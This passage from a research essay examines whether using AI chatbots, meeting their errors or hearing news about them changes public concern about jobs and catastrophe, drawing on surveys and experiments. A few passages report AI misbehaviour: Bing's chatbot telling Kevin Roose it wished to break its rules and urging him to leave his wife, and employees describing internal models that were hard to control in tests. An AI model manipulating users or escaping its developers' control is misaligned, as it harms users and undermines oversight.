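The estimates are also consistent with a substantial effect. An extra 0.37 percentage points a month would add up to 8 to 9 points over two years, which is more than the 5-point difference in estimated risk between workers in more and less exposed occupations. The more exposed workers could be right that they are in more danger, and this study might not have detected it. When the researchers instead measured exposure with a score from Anthropic, they found a statistically significant 11% fall in vacancies. They distrust that result because the score reflects how much people actually use AI, which may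 be highest in industries that were already cutting jobs.

The average prediction of 20% is harder to defend. For one in five workers to lose their job to AI within two years, about 0.9% would have to lose it every month. About 1.1% of US workers become unemployed in a typical month for any reason, so the total would nearly double. No such increase had happened by the end of 2025. The prediction would require a sharp break from the past. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether it reflects foresight or a misreading of personal experience.

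So far, people who don't use AI have been more likely to be laid off. HCAMag's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs* reports a Gallup study in which 62% of laid-off workers had used AI in their job once a year or less, compared with 50% of people still employed. People who rarely or never used AI therefore had about 1.6 times the odds of being laid off. The difference remained after Gallup accounted for age, education and industry. Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* reports a much larger difference among tech workers, with infrequent users three times as likely to lose their jobs as regular users.

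Users may therefore be wrong to think they are in more danger than colleagues who avoid AI, at least for now. They could still be right about the longer term, if employers first keep the staff who work well with AI and later find they need fewer of them. But People Matters reports that the same study found little evidence that laid-off workers blamed AI directly. Many of these job losses may have had nothing to do with AI, in which case they are weak evidence of who will be at risk if it does start replacing people.

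### The 2023 experiment and the 2026 survey

In the British experiment of July 2023, using ChatGPT had no effect on average on people's fear for their own jobs. This seems to conflict with the American survey, but the two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | British experiment | American survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI used | ChatGPT as of July 2023 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and others, up to March 2026 |
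| Amount of use | About half an hour | Median of five hours a week |
| Tasks | The same three text tasks for everyone | The worker's own |
| Who decided who used AI | The researchers, at random | Workers and their employers |
| Question about job loss | Likely or unlikely within five years | Probability within two years |
| Result | No average change | 7 points higher among users |

The difference in the amount of use could alone explain the different results. Even if every extra weekly hour really raises a worker's estimated risk by 0.32 percentage points, half an hour would raise it by only 0.16 points, which is too small for an experiment with 1,041 people to detect.

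The British question would also have missed the most common difference in the American data, which is that many non-users thought their jobs were almost certainly safe and fewer users did. Haslberger and colleagues counted only whether people thought job loss was likely, and a person whose estimate rose substantially, from 2% to 20%, would still call it unlikely.

Better models probably matter too, since people learn something different from using a chatbot that can finish a day's work than from using one that improves an email. But the Gallup panel gives little support to the idea that better models explain everything. As of early 2026, the gap between frequent and occasional users had been widest in 2024, although models had improved enormously since then. Changes in who used AI frequently may have hidden an effect of better models, because frequent users in 2024 were a smaller and probably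 more technical group.

Unlike the British experiment, the American survey can't rule out that workers in threatened jobs were more likely to use AI. If this explains most of the 7-point gap, the results don't conflict, because using AI may not increase fear at all. An earlier international survey that Haslberger and colleagues cite found that people who often used computers and similar technology at work felt slightly less at risk from automation.

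Haslberger and colleagues suggest that their participants felt safe because they were early adopters. In July 2023, someone who could use ChatGPT well had an advantage over most of their colleagues. By the end of 2025, more than a third of American workers were using AI in their jobs, so knowing how to use it was no longer a large advantage. A worker in 2026 may learn as much about what AI can do as one did in 2023, but be less reassured by knowing how to use it.

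## Encounters with AI failures and unexpected abilities

Workers who come to fear for their jobs by using AI have usually watched it do their work well. A flood or heatwave is different because it is unusual and people can see that something is wrong. The closest equivalents for AI are a chatbot that fails or does harm, and a chatbot that does something its user thought no machine could do. These two experiences need not affect concern in the same way, since a failure can make AI look dangerous, useless or both.

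### Errors, surprises and the risk of catastrophe

Take again the user who splits the risk of catastrophe into the chance that AI becomes very powerful and the chance that it then does great harm. With invented numbers, different encounters might change those estimates like this:

| Encounter | Chance that AI becomes very powerful | Chance of great harm if it does | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
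| None | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| The chatbot invents a court case | 15% | 60% | 9% |
| It does something the user thought impossible, and behaves well | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| It does something the user thought impossible, and ignores instructions | 30% | 60% | 18% |

After AI invents a court case, the user trusts it less but also thinks a catastrophe is slightly less likely, because AI now seems too weak to cause one. A survey question about only "bad experiences with AI" would group this user with the one in the last row, whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe nearly doubled.

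For catastrophic risk, a surprising AI ability resembles a heatwave more than an error does. Climate scientists expect temperatures to keep rising, and people who fear an AI catastrophe expect AI's abilities to keep growing, so both are signs of the increase they expect. For harm to society, a harmful failure or misuse is more like extreme weather. Someone whose face appears in a fake video has already suffered part of what people fear from AI, just as a flood victim has with climate change.

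### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of how people react when they see an algorithm err. The studies had 361, 206, 410, 1,036 and 354 participants. The algorithm was a statistical model based on past data, not a chatbot. In three studies, people predicted how successful business school students would be compared with their classmates. In the other two, they guessed how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers.

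The first study had four groups. One made 15 practice predictions about students and saw the right answer after each. The second saw the model's predictions with the right answers, the third did both, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students. They earned $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the right answer.

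Betting on the model was worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for people betting on their own predictions. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. In three of the four, this was clearly true even of people who had seen the model do better than the human. The correlation between seeing both sets of predictions and refusing to bet on the model ranged from about 0.12 to 0.38, compared with an average correlation of about 0.1 between experience and opinion in climate research.

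Seeing the model make mistakes also lowered people's confidence in it, by between 0.2 and 0.7 standard deviations. Seeing a human make larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four studies. Some of the drop in confidence may be self-justification, since people rated their confidence only after choosing.

These participants lost confidence in the model's accuracy, which is different from thinking it dangerous. They may have expected too much of it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. Participants in the first study who had seen no predictions were indeed more confident in the model than in themselves. The model's predictions were off by 23 percentiles on average, which would disappoint anyone who expected precision.

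Errors probably put chatbot users off less than they did the participants, who saw the right answer every time. Someone who asks a chatbot for the date of a battle may never learn that the answer was wrong. Chatbot users can also edit an answer or ask again. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

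### Users who meet errors and still like AI

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025 about their good and bad experiences with generative AI. Most of the 897 users had a positive opinion of both its abilities and its impact, and the 57% of users who considered themselves proficient were more positive than the others. Most of the 63 non-users had negative opinions.

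Most users remembered a good experience with generative AI, and most did not remember a bad one. Some of those who didn't may still have encountered failures. When people explained their opinion of its abilities, 15% mentioned false or made-up information. One participant called it a great tool "as long as you are aware that it can make mistakes". People like this may consider an invented fact a known defect of a useful product rather than a bad experience. Others, such as the participant who described AI as unbiased and "fact based", may not notice the errors.

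Selection could produce the same pattern, since people may stop using a chatbot after it badly misleads them. The recruitment notice also mentioned generative AI, which probably attracted people who like it.

Another difficulty is that people have to use chatbots to see them fail, so those who see the most errors may also be the keenest users. For example, Kanoh (2026), in *What Determines Acceptance of the Generative AI Age*, analysed answers from 1,528 adults in Japan aged 20 to 42 in October 2023, when only 22% of them had used generative AI. On a scale of 1 to 10 for how much they welcomed its spread, their average rating was 5.5. Users had nearly four times the odds of giving a higher rating than similar non-users, a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations.

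People also rated how often they had encountered incorrect information when using a chatbot, from 1 (never) to 10 (frequently). Men averaged 2.4 and women 1.9, while people living alone averaged 2.6 and others 2.0. The groups that reported more frequent errors, men and people living alone, also used chatbots more and welcomed AI more. The averages are low because most respondents had never used a chatbot. If every non-user answered 1, the users must have averaged about 6, so they encountered errors fairly often and still welcomed AI.

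Kanoh concludes that encountering misinformation had little association with welcoming AI, but gives no figure for this. The paper's main statistical model includes AI use but not encounters with errors. To find the effect of errors, researchers would need to compare people who use chatbots equally often but have encountered different numbers of errors. The survey is part of a panel study, but Kanoh used only one round, so the results also can't show whether anyone changed their mind after a chatbot misled them.

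### Daily users in Generation Z

If regular use slowly reveals what is wrong with AI, frequent users should become more negative over time. Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026) offers some support for this. It reports a survey of 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29, carried out in February and March 2026, and compares the answers with those from a year earlier:

| Feeling about AI | Everyone, 2026 | Change since 2025 | Daily users, 2026 | Change since 2025 | Never use AI, 2026 |
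|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 22% | Down 14 points | 44% | Down 18 points | 4% |
| Hopeful | 18% | Down 9 points | 38% | Down 11 points | 2% |
| Angry | 31% | Up 9 points | 18% | No clear change | 59% |
| Anxious | 42% | No clear change | 28% | No clear change | 60% |

Daily users lost much of their enthusiasm but did not clearly become angrier or more anxious. There were only about 350 of them, so a rise of around five points in either feeling could have gone undetected.

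In Gallup's figures, people who never use AI are more than three times as likely to be angry about it as daily users. An April article in Fortune (2026) concluded nearly the opposite, that the more young people engage with AI, the worse they feel about it. Excitement did fall more among daily users than among young people as a whole, but it had also started higher among daily users, 62% of whom were excited the year before.

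CleanTechnica's *With Wider Use, The Dangers Of AI Become Apparent To More People* quotes John Protzko, a psychologist at Central Connecticut State University, who suggested that people who use AI consistently "easily see its shortcomings". This could explain why daily users became less excited. Among all the young people surveyed, agreement that AI helps people finish work faster also fell by 10 points, to 56%, which suggests disappointment with what it can do. But chatbots improved greatly over that year, so to be disappointed, users would have to have raised their expectations even faster. Perhaps daily users became less excited because the novelty had worn off.

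Shortcomings that people discover through daily use can't explain most of the anger. If daily users' anger did not change, anger must have risen by 11 or 12 points on average among everyone else, who see less of AI's faults firsthand. Protzko also blamed companies for adopting AI with the promise of not having to hire young workers. Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, gave a similar explanation in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) and noted that the oldest members of Gen Z, who are most likely to be looking for work, are the angriest.

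Gallup's full report, *The AI Paradox* (2026), links the growing scepticism to worries about learning as well as work. Eight in ten respondents thought using AI to finish tasks faster would probably make learning harder in the future. Among those with jobs, 48% thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, up from 37% a year earlier. Seeing a chatbot do their homework perfectly could lead a student to these conclusions.

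Protzko's earlier research points towards normalization. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (Protzko and Schooler, 2023) reports that personal experience with a new technology reduces the belief that it corrupts the young. This fits the large gap between daily users and people who never use AI, though selection could also explain that gap.

### A journalist's conversation with Bing

In February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, spent about two hours talking to a new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Its messages described a wish to break its rules, declared love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. Days earlier, Roose had praised the new Bing and planned to make it his main search engine. After the conversation, he wrote that it had left him deeply unsettled. He no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with such systems,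 and worried more that they would learn to influence people and persuade them to do harmful things.

Roose's session is close to the last row of the first table, because the chatbot was much more fluent and persuasive than he expected and was out of its makers' control. It also shows that one session can change a person's view of AI within days, even if it does them no lasting harm. Roose immediately connected the experience to a larger risk.

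Other people might not have made that connection. Roose was a technology journalist who was deliberately testing the chatbot's limits. A user who only wanted a restaurant recommendation might have laughed at the same messages or reported them as a bug. Few people had the chance to have a similar conversation, because Microsoft restricted the length of conversations soon afterwards. Most people who know about Roose's conversation read about it, so any effect on them came from news rather than direct experience.

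### Staff at AI companies

Staff at the companies that build AI models are usually the first to see unexpected abilities. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees doubt their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources described models that were far more capable than the public ones and that staff had found hard to contain or control even in tests.

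Here too, people saw surprising ability together with a loss of control. Weber attributes technical experts' calm about nuclear power to their daily exposure to it, yet many AI researchers are alarmed despite working with AI every day. This may be because a nuclear engineer works with much the same reactor for decades, so its safe record is evidence that it will be safe next year. AI researchers soon have to move from a model they are used to to a stronger one, and the old model's record is a poor guide to how the new one will behave.

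But these employees are weak evidence about how the public would react:

- **They are not typical people.** Some joined AI companies, especially Anthropic, because they already thought AI could be catastrophic. They are likely to see a strange test result as a warning.
- **They know things that users don't.** They can read internal safety tests and discuss them with colleagues who understand them. If they become more worried, the reason may be what they have read and heard, and not what happened when they used a model themselves.
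- **They use different models.** A member of the public who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday does not see a model evade its restrictions in a test.

It is also unclear how many employees are worried. Two dozen sources can describe a debate but can't show how common the worry is, and people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a journalist. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition for tools to "deliberately pace" the development of frontier AI. That count is firmer, but it measures support for a policy rather than worry, and many thousands of employees at these companies did not sign.

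The order of events doesn't show that new abilities caused the concern either. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a burst of new capabilities in September fuelled a debate inside OpenAI about how far and how fast to go. The petition had come out weeks earlier, so staff were already worried, though the new models may have made their worries more urgent. A company could learn more by asking staff to estimate catastrophic risk just before and just after they first use a new model.

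### Connecting an incident to a larger risk

Floods seem to raise concern about the climate mainly among people who blame climate change for them. The equivalent question for AI is whether people who get a false answer from a chatbot or come across a deepfake (a fake image, video or recording made with AI) connect it with what AI might do to society or humanity.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* provides some evidence from participants who each read one of 24 short scenarios. Half of them read a version in which something went wrong. All participants then described a possible consequence. About 20 people read each version.

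Most participants thought of consequences for the people in the scenarios. When a chatbot gave a student false information about a public figure, 16 participants mentioned trouble at school or university. When it invented a law about garden fences, 17 mentioned legal trouble. In the deepfake scenario, the news shows compromising images of a celebrity, who says they are fake. Twelve participants mentioned damage to the celebrity's reputation, but fewer than one in five mentioned that the public might stop trusting information.

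Some failures made people think about wider consequences. Twelve people said a writer who used a chatbot to invent a fatal train accident would spread false beliefs. But for each of the 24 failures, fewer than a fifth of readers mentioned job losses or AI escaping human control.

The question encouraged narrow answers by asking people to consider their own role in the scenario. But before reading a scenario, 13% had mentioned job losses when explaining their opinion of AI's impact, 12% the environment and 10% a loss of creativity or critical thinking. So people can worry about AI's effect on society and still see a particular failure as a private problem, as Mutz's research on unemployment would suggest.

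People's sense of what is likely may also come more from the news than from their own use of chatbots. The failures people came up with on their own were mostly false or poor answers, which they could have seen firsthand. But they tended to rate misuse by other people as more likely. Everyone who read about students using AI to write their essays thought it very likely in real life, while only one person thought the same of a chatbot replying with gibberish.

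Unlike flood victims, people who encounter a deepfake may not know it. A voter who believes a fake recording of a candidate has been harmed by AI, but the experience gives them no reason to worry about AI. Another voter may mistake a real recording for a fake and become more worried. A count of survey respondents who say they have seen a deepfake would therefore leave out some who were fooled and include some who had never seen one.

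These studies measured whether people trust an algorithm after it makes a mistake, whether users like AI, and what consequences people imagine when it fails. None measured concern about AI harming society or causing a catastrophe both before and after a person encountered a real AI failure or unexpected ability.

An experiment could do this fairly cheaply. Researchers could ask people which of several tasks a chatbot can do, then show each person the chatbot succeeding at a task they had thought impossible for it, failing at one they had thought easy, or doing what they expected. Half of the people in each of these three conditions would also read a sentence linking what they saw to a larger risk, like the sentences about heatwaves and floods that Thomas-Walters and colleagues used. Afterwards, everyone would separately estimate how likely AI is to become very powerful and, if it does, how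 likely it is to do great harm. With about 400 people in each of the six resulting groups, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two of them.

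## Rising use and rising concern in whole populations

Far more Americans use chatbots than three years ago, and more Americans worry about AI than before ChatGPT came out. But the rise in use doesn't seem to explain the rise in worry. AI users mostly worry slightly less than non-users, and the timing of the two trends doesn't match well either.

### Use and concern since 2021

Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) puts the share of US adults who use ChatGPT at 18% in 2023 and 44% in February 2026. Up to 2025, Pew asked whether people had ever *used* ChatGPT, but in 2026 it asked which of several chatbots they ever *use*. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up might no longer count as a user, so the true rise may be larger.

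Another question in these surveys is whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of people aged 18 to 29 who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in June 2026. Other age groups took quite different paths:

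| Age | Use ChatGPT, 2023 | Use ChatGPT, 2026 | More concerned, Dec 2022 | More concerned, Aug 2023 | More concerned, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 61% | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 21% | 55% | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 13% | 37% | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 4% | 19% | 45% | 61% | 59% |
| All adults | 18% | 44% | 38% | 52% | 52% |

Overall concern rose by 14 points in the eight months after ChatGPT came out, when few people had tried it. Among people aged 65 and over, concern rose by 16 points, although only 4% had used ChatGPT. Even if all of those users had become more concerned than excited, they would account for at most 4 of the 16 points, so at least 12 must have come from people who had never used it.

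Since August 2023, the share of adults who use ChatGPT has more than doubled, while overall concern about AI is at the same level as it was then. But concern rose by 13 points among the youngest adults and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, though ChatGPT use grew by more than 20 points in both groups.

Chatbot use probably explains little of the fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64, even though the fall looks like normalization. If becoming a user lowered concern by 10 points, about the largest drop that Haslberger and colleagues found after half an hour with ChatGPT, the extra 24% of this age group who now use it would lower the group's overall concern by only 2.4 points. About a fifth of the group is also new since 2023, because people in their late forties have aged into it and people in their early sixties have aged out. The new members came from a less worried age group,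 which could explain another 2 points or so. More than half of the fall is still unexplained. The share who were more excited than concerned only rose from 7% to 8%, so most of the change was towards mixed feelings.

Changes in use explain the past year even less well. Concern among the under-30s rose from 47% to 55%, while their use of ChatGPT barely grew, from 58% to 61%. Among people aged 50 to 64, use grew much faster, from 25% to 37%, but concern fell. The change in wording could have hidden some growth in use among the young, but Gallup also found that just over half of Generation Z used AI at least weekly in both 2025 and 2026. Young people who already used AI may still have become more worried as they gained experience with it.

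### A second series with a different path

Bentley University and Gallup ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who say it does rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and from 36% to 47% among adults under 30.

The overall figure was already 40% in 2023, so it shows no rise over the longer period. Among the under-30s it was only 30% then. If they make up a fifth of adults, everyone else must have become about 5 points less negative on average over the three years. So both surveys show young adults becoming more negative since 2023 and older adults, taken together, becoming less so. The surveys differ on the past year, when the Bentley-Gallup figure rose by 8 points and the overall figure for concern rose by only 2. Whether AI does harm and whether it makes you feel concerned are different questions, and a person can change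 their answer to one without changing the other.

Americans also came to rate AI as more capable. Since 2023, the share who say AI is worse than people has fallen by 7 points for driving a car and by 5 points for giving medical advice. Yet the share who think AI does more harm than good ended up almost where it started. Evidently, a population can come to see AI as more capable without thinking worse of it.

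People aged 50 to 64 seem to have become calmer about AI in general but no more hopeful about its effect on jobs. According to Pew Research Center, the share of this group who were more concerned than excited about AI fell from 56% to 47% between 2024 and 2026, while the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 69% to 72%.

Neither series separates out catastrophic risk. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A single poll can't show whether that figure has risen as people have taken up chatbots.

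### How the total can rise while users stay calmer

Concern in a whole population is an average of users and non-users, weighted by how many there are of each:

total concern = share who use AI × concern among users + share who don't × concern among non-users

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of users and 55% of non-users are concerned. If 20% of people use AI, total concern is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 55% = 52%. If use grows to 50% and concern within each group stays the same, the total falls to 47.5%. But if something else, such as alarming news, also raises concern by 10 points in both groups, then 50% of users and 65% of non-users are concerned, and the total is 57.5%. Total concern has then risen along with use, even though the share of users who are concerned is still 15 points lower than the share of non-users.

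It would be natural to read this as a story in which AI reassures its users while the news frightens everyone. But exactly the same survey results could come from the opposite story. The table follows 1,000 people and gives the number who are concerned before and after use spreads:

| | People | Use reassures, news alarms everyone | Use alarms, news does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI from the start | 200 | 80 → 100 | 80 → 80 |
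| Started using AI | 300 | 165 → 150 | 115 → 170 |
| Never used AI | 500 | 275 → 325 | 325 → 325 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 520 → 575 | 520 → 575 |

In the second story, only the new users change their minds, and they become much *more* worried. They still end up less worried than people who never use AI, because their concern was low to begin with. In both stories, a pollster who questions a new sample each time would find 40% of users and 55% of non-users concerned at the start, and 50% and 65% at the end. To tell the stories apart, the pollster would have to ask the same 300 people before and after they started using AI.

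Concern can rise among both users and non-users without anyone changing their mind. Suppose use has no effect and half of the 300 new users were already concerned. As a group, they are less concerned than the other non-users but more concerned than the existing users. When they start using chatbots, concern rises from 40% to 46% among users and from 55% to 58% among non-users, but the total stays at 52%.

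Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) gives a real example of a calmer group growing, though it grouped people by how much they had heard about AI, not by whether they used it. In December 2022, 31% of people who had heard a lot about AI were more concerned than excited, compared with 39% of those who had heard a little. By August 2023, the group that had heard a lot had grown from 26% to 33% of adults. If concern within each group had stayed the same, this growth would have lowered overall concern by about half a point. Instead, concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and by 19 points among those who had heard a little, which far outweighed the effect of the change in group size.

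People may also understand the question differently now. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 29% of Americans named chatbots as the first kind of AI that came to mind, while 8% named robots or something from science fiction. Hardly anyone would have mentioned a chatbot like ChatGPT in 2021, so some of the rise in concern may come from people judging a different technology.

### Is the news responsible?

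If most of the people who became worried in 2023 had never used ChatGPT, they may have been reacting to what they read and heard. Experiments show that this can happen. Margalit and Raviv gave online workers comments about AI that shifted the workers' views for days. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that stories of future catastrophe raised concern in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

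Still, concern doesn't simply rise with how much people hear about AI. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% in August 2023 to 48% in February 2026, but overall concern did not rise. In the February survey, people who had heard a lot were about as likely as those who had heard a little to expect AI to be bad for society (39% and 41%), but more likely to expect it to be good (20% and 13%). Enthusiasts follow AI news too, so this comparison also suffers from selection. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a US survey in which people who followed AI news tended to report both more trust and more fear.

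Trends from other countries also make it hard to separate the effect of news from the effect of use. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and a similar number of different adults in summer 2023 about several decisions that AI might make or help with. The share of answers that called AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%. Any of three developments over the same period could have caused the change: the share of Swiss news articles that mentioned AI tripled, politicians raised the subject more often in parliament, and ChatGPT became available to anyone with an internet connection.

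#### A Dutch test of ChatGPT news

Dubèl and colleagues could separate some of these influences because they asked the same members of a Dutch online panel about ChatGPT four times between January and October 2023. The analysis began with 1,212 people, and 750 remained at the end.

The researchers used a language model to label each sentence about ChatGPT in that year's news articles as positive, neutral or negative. Each person surveyed also reported how many days a week they read each of 17 news outlets. The researchers combined the labels with these reports to estimate how much positive and negative coverage each person had probably seen in the four weeks before each survey.

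The share of people who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% to 88%. News coverage helped, and people who saw more of it learned of ChatGPT sooner. The researchers estimate that, among otherwise average people who had not heard of ChatGPT, 54% of those with high exposure to news about it would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure.

But the tone of the news didn't detectably change what people thought ChatGPT would do to society. They rated this from 1 (make society worse) to 7 (make it better), and the average was 3.6 at both the start and the end. After accounting for people's earlier answers, coverage that was one standard deviation more negative lowered the rating by 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.08. A large effect is unlikely, at least in 2023.

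This doesn't rule out an effect of news on concern. The researchers asked about reading habits only once and didn't know which articles anyone had read. Coverage also became slightly less negative over the year, so they couldn't study a period of alarm. And they could detect an effect only if readers of different outlets came to think differently. If a frightening story reaches everyone within a day through television, friends and social media, everyone's concern may rise together, and comparing those readers wouldn't show it.

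The Dutch survey recorded whether people had never heard of ChatGPT, had only heard of it, had tried it a few times or used it regularly. Dubèl and colleagues merged the last three answers into one for their analysis. If they separated them, they could test whether people's view of ChatGPT's effect on society changed after they first tried it.

#### Why news is harder to separate from use than from weather

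The European climate study by Peisker and colleagues found that national news raised concern, which doesn't necessarily conflict with the Dutch result. Peisker and colleagues studied regional averages, which vary much less than individual people do, so the same effect would look far smaller on the Dutch scale, perhaps too small for the panel to detect. Their study also measured the amount of coverage, while the Dutch finding is about its tone.

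Peisker and colleagues could estimate the role of news because weather varies from place to place. One region can have a warm month while another has a cool one, although both get the same national news. A new chatbot usually reaches a whole country on the same day as the headlines about it, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. This is another reason to study offices that get a chatbot at different times, since their staff follow much the same news.

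### An hour of argument

People also hear about AI risk in talks and conversations, where someone sets out a whole argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers an event at Harvard in March 2026. The speaker, Nate Soares, runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions at the end.

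Beforehand and afterwards, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median rose from 50% to 70%, which is only one range higher, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

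People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. Myers and colleagues similarly found that people who were less engaged with climate change learned more from experience. If the wider public responds in the same way, arguments about AI should have had their largest effect when they were new to most people. Overall concern in the United States did jump in 2023 and then level off, but one evening at Harvard is very weak evidence for that explanation.

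The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their average estimate was already about three times the average that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answer they think is expected, even anonymously. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study themselves. Nobody asked the audience again later, so the change may have faded as quickly as the worries of Noy and Zhang's professionals.

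The share of the audience who put the risk at 40% or more rose 8 points, from 57% to 65%. Half an hour with ChatGPT reduced agreement that AI is a serious threat to humanity by about as much. The two groups and questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but an hour of argument could plausibly offset the reassurance from a session of ordinary use.

Many young people have a milder version of this conversation at home. In Gallup's survey of Generation Z, 59% of school students had talked with their parents about AI. Of those, 83% had discussed how it might affect the world and 79% had discussed the risks of relying on it too much. Through these conversations, parents who have never used a chatbot can pass on their worries to children who use one every day.

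### Politics and prospects

Shifts in concern by party are a clearer example of concern changing for reasons other than use. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 2023, and that the gap had vanished by 2025. By June 2026 it had reversed, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited, according to Roser. But 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans used chatbots in February 2026, so a difference in how many people use AI can't explain the new gap. The same experience could still affect the two parties differently.

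A change of president probably played some part. Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024, under Joe Biden, to 74% in 2026, under Donald Trump. Among Republicans, it fell from 70% to 61%. Those answers are more about the government than about AI, but people who don't trust the government to regulate AI have a reason to worry more about AI.

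For young adults, the job market is a more likely cause. Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski, who linked their anger to the shortage of entry-level jobs, contrasted them in Axios with mid-career people who are "playing around with AI" without feeling as threatened. That would fit the divergence between people under 30 and those aged 50 to 64. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in the Bentley-Gallup survey the share of people aged 45 to 59 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 75% to 84% in a year. Older workers may expect other people to lose their jobs.

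*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. By their own account, they became more dependent on AI, while both their positive and their negative attitudes towards it weakened. Young Americans as a whole were becoming more worried about AI during this period. The study was small and had no comparison with non-users, so it can't establish that using AI weakened the participants' attitudes.
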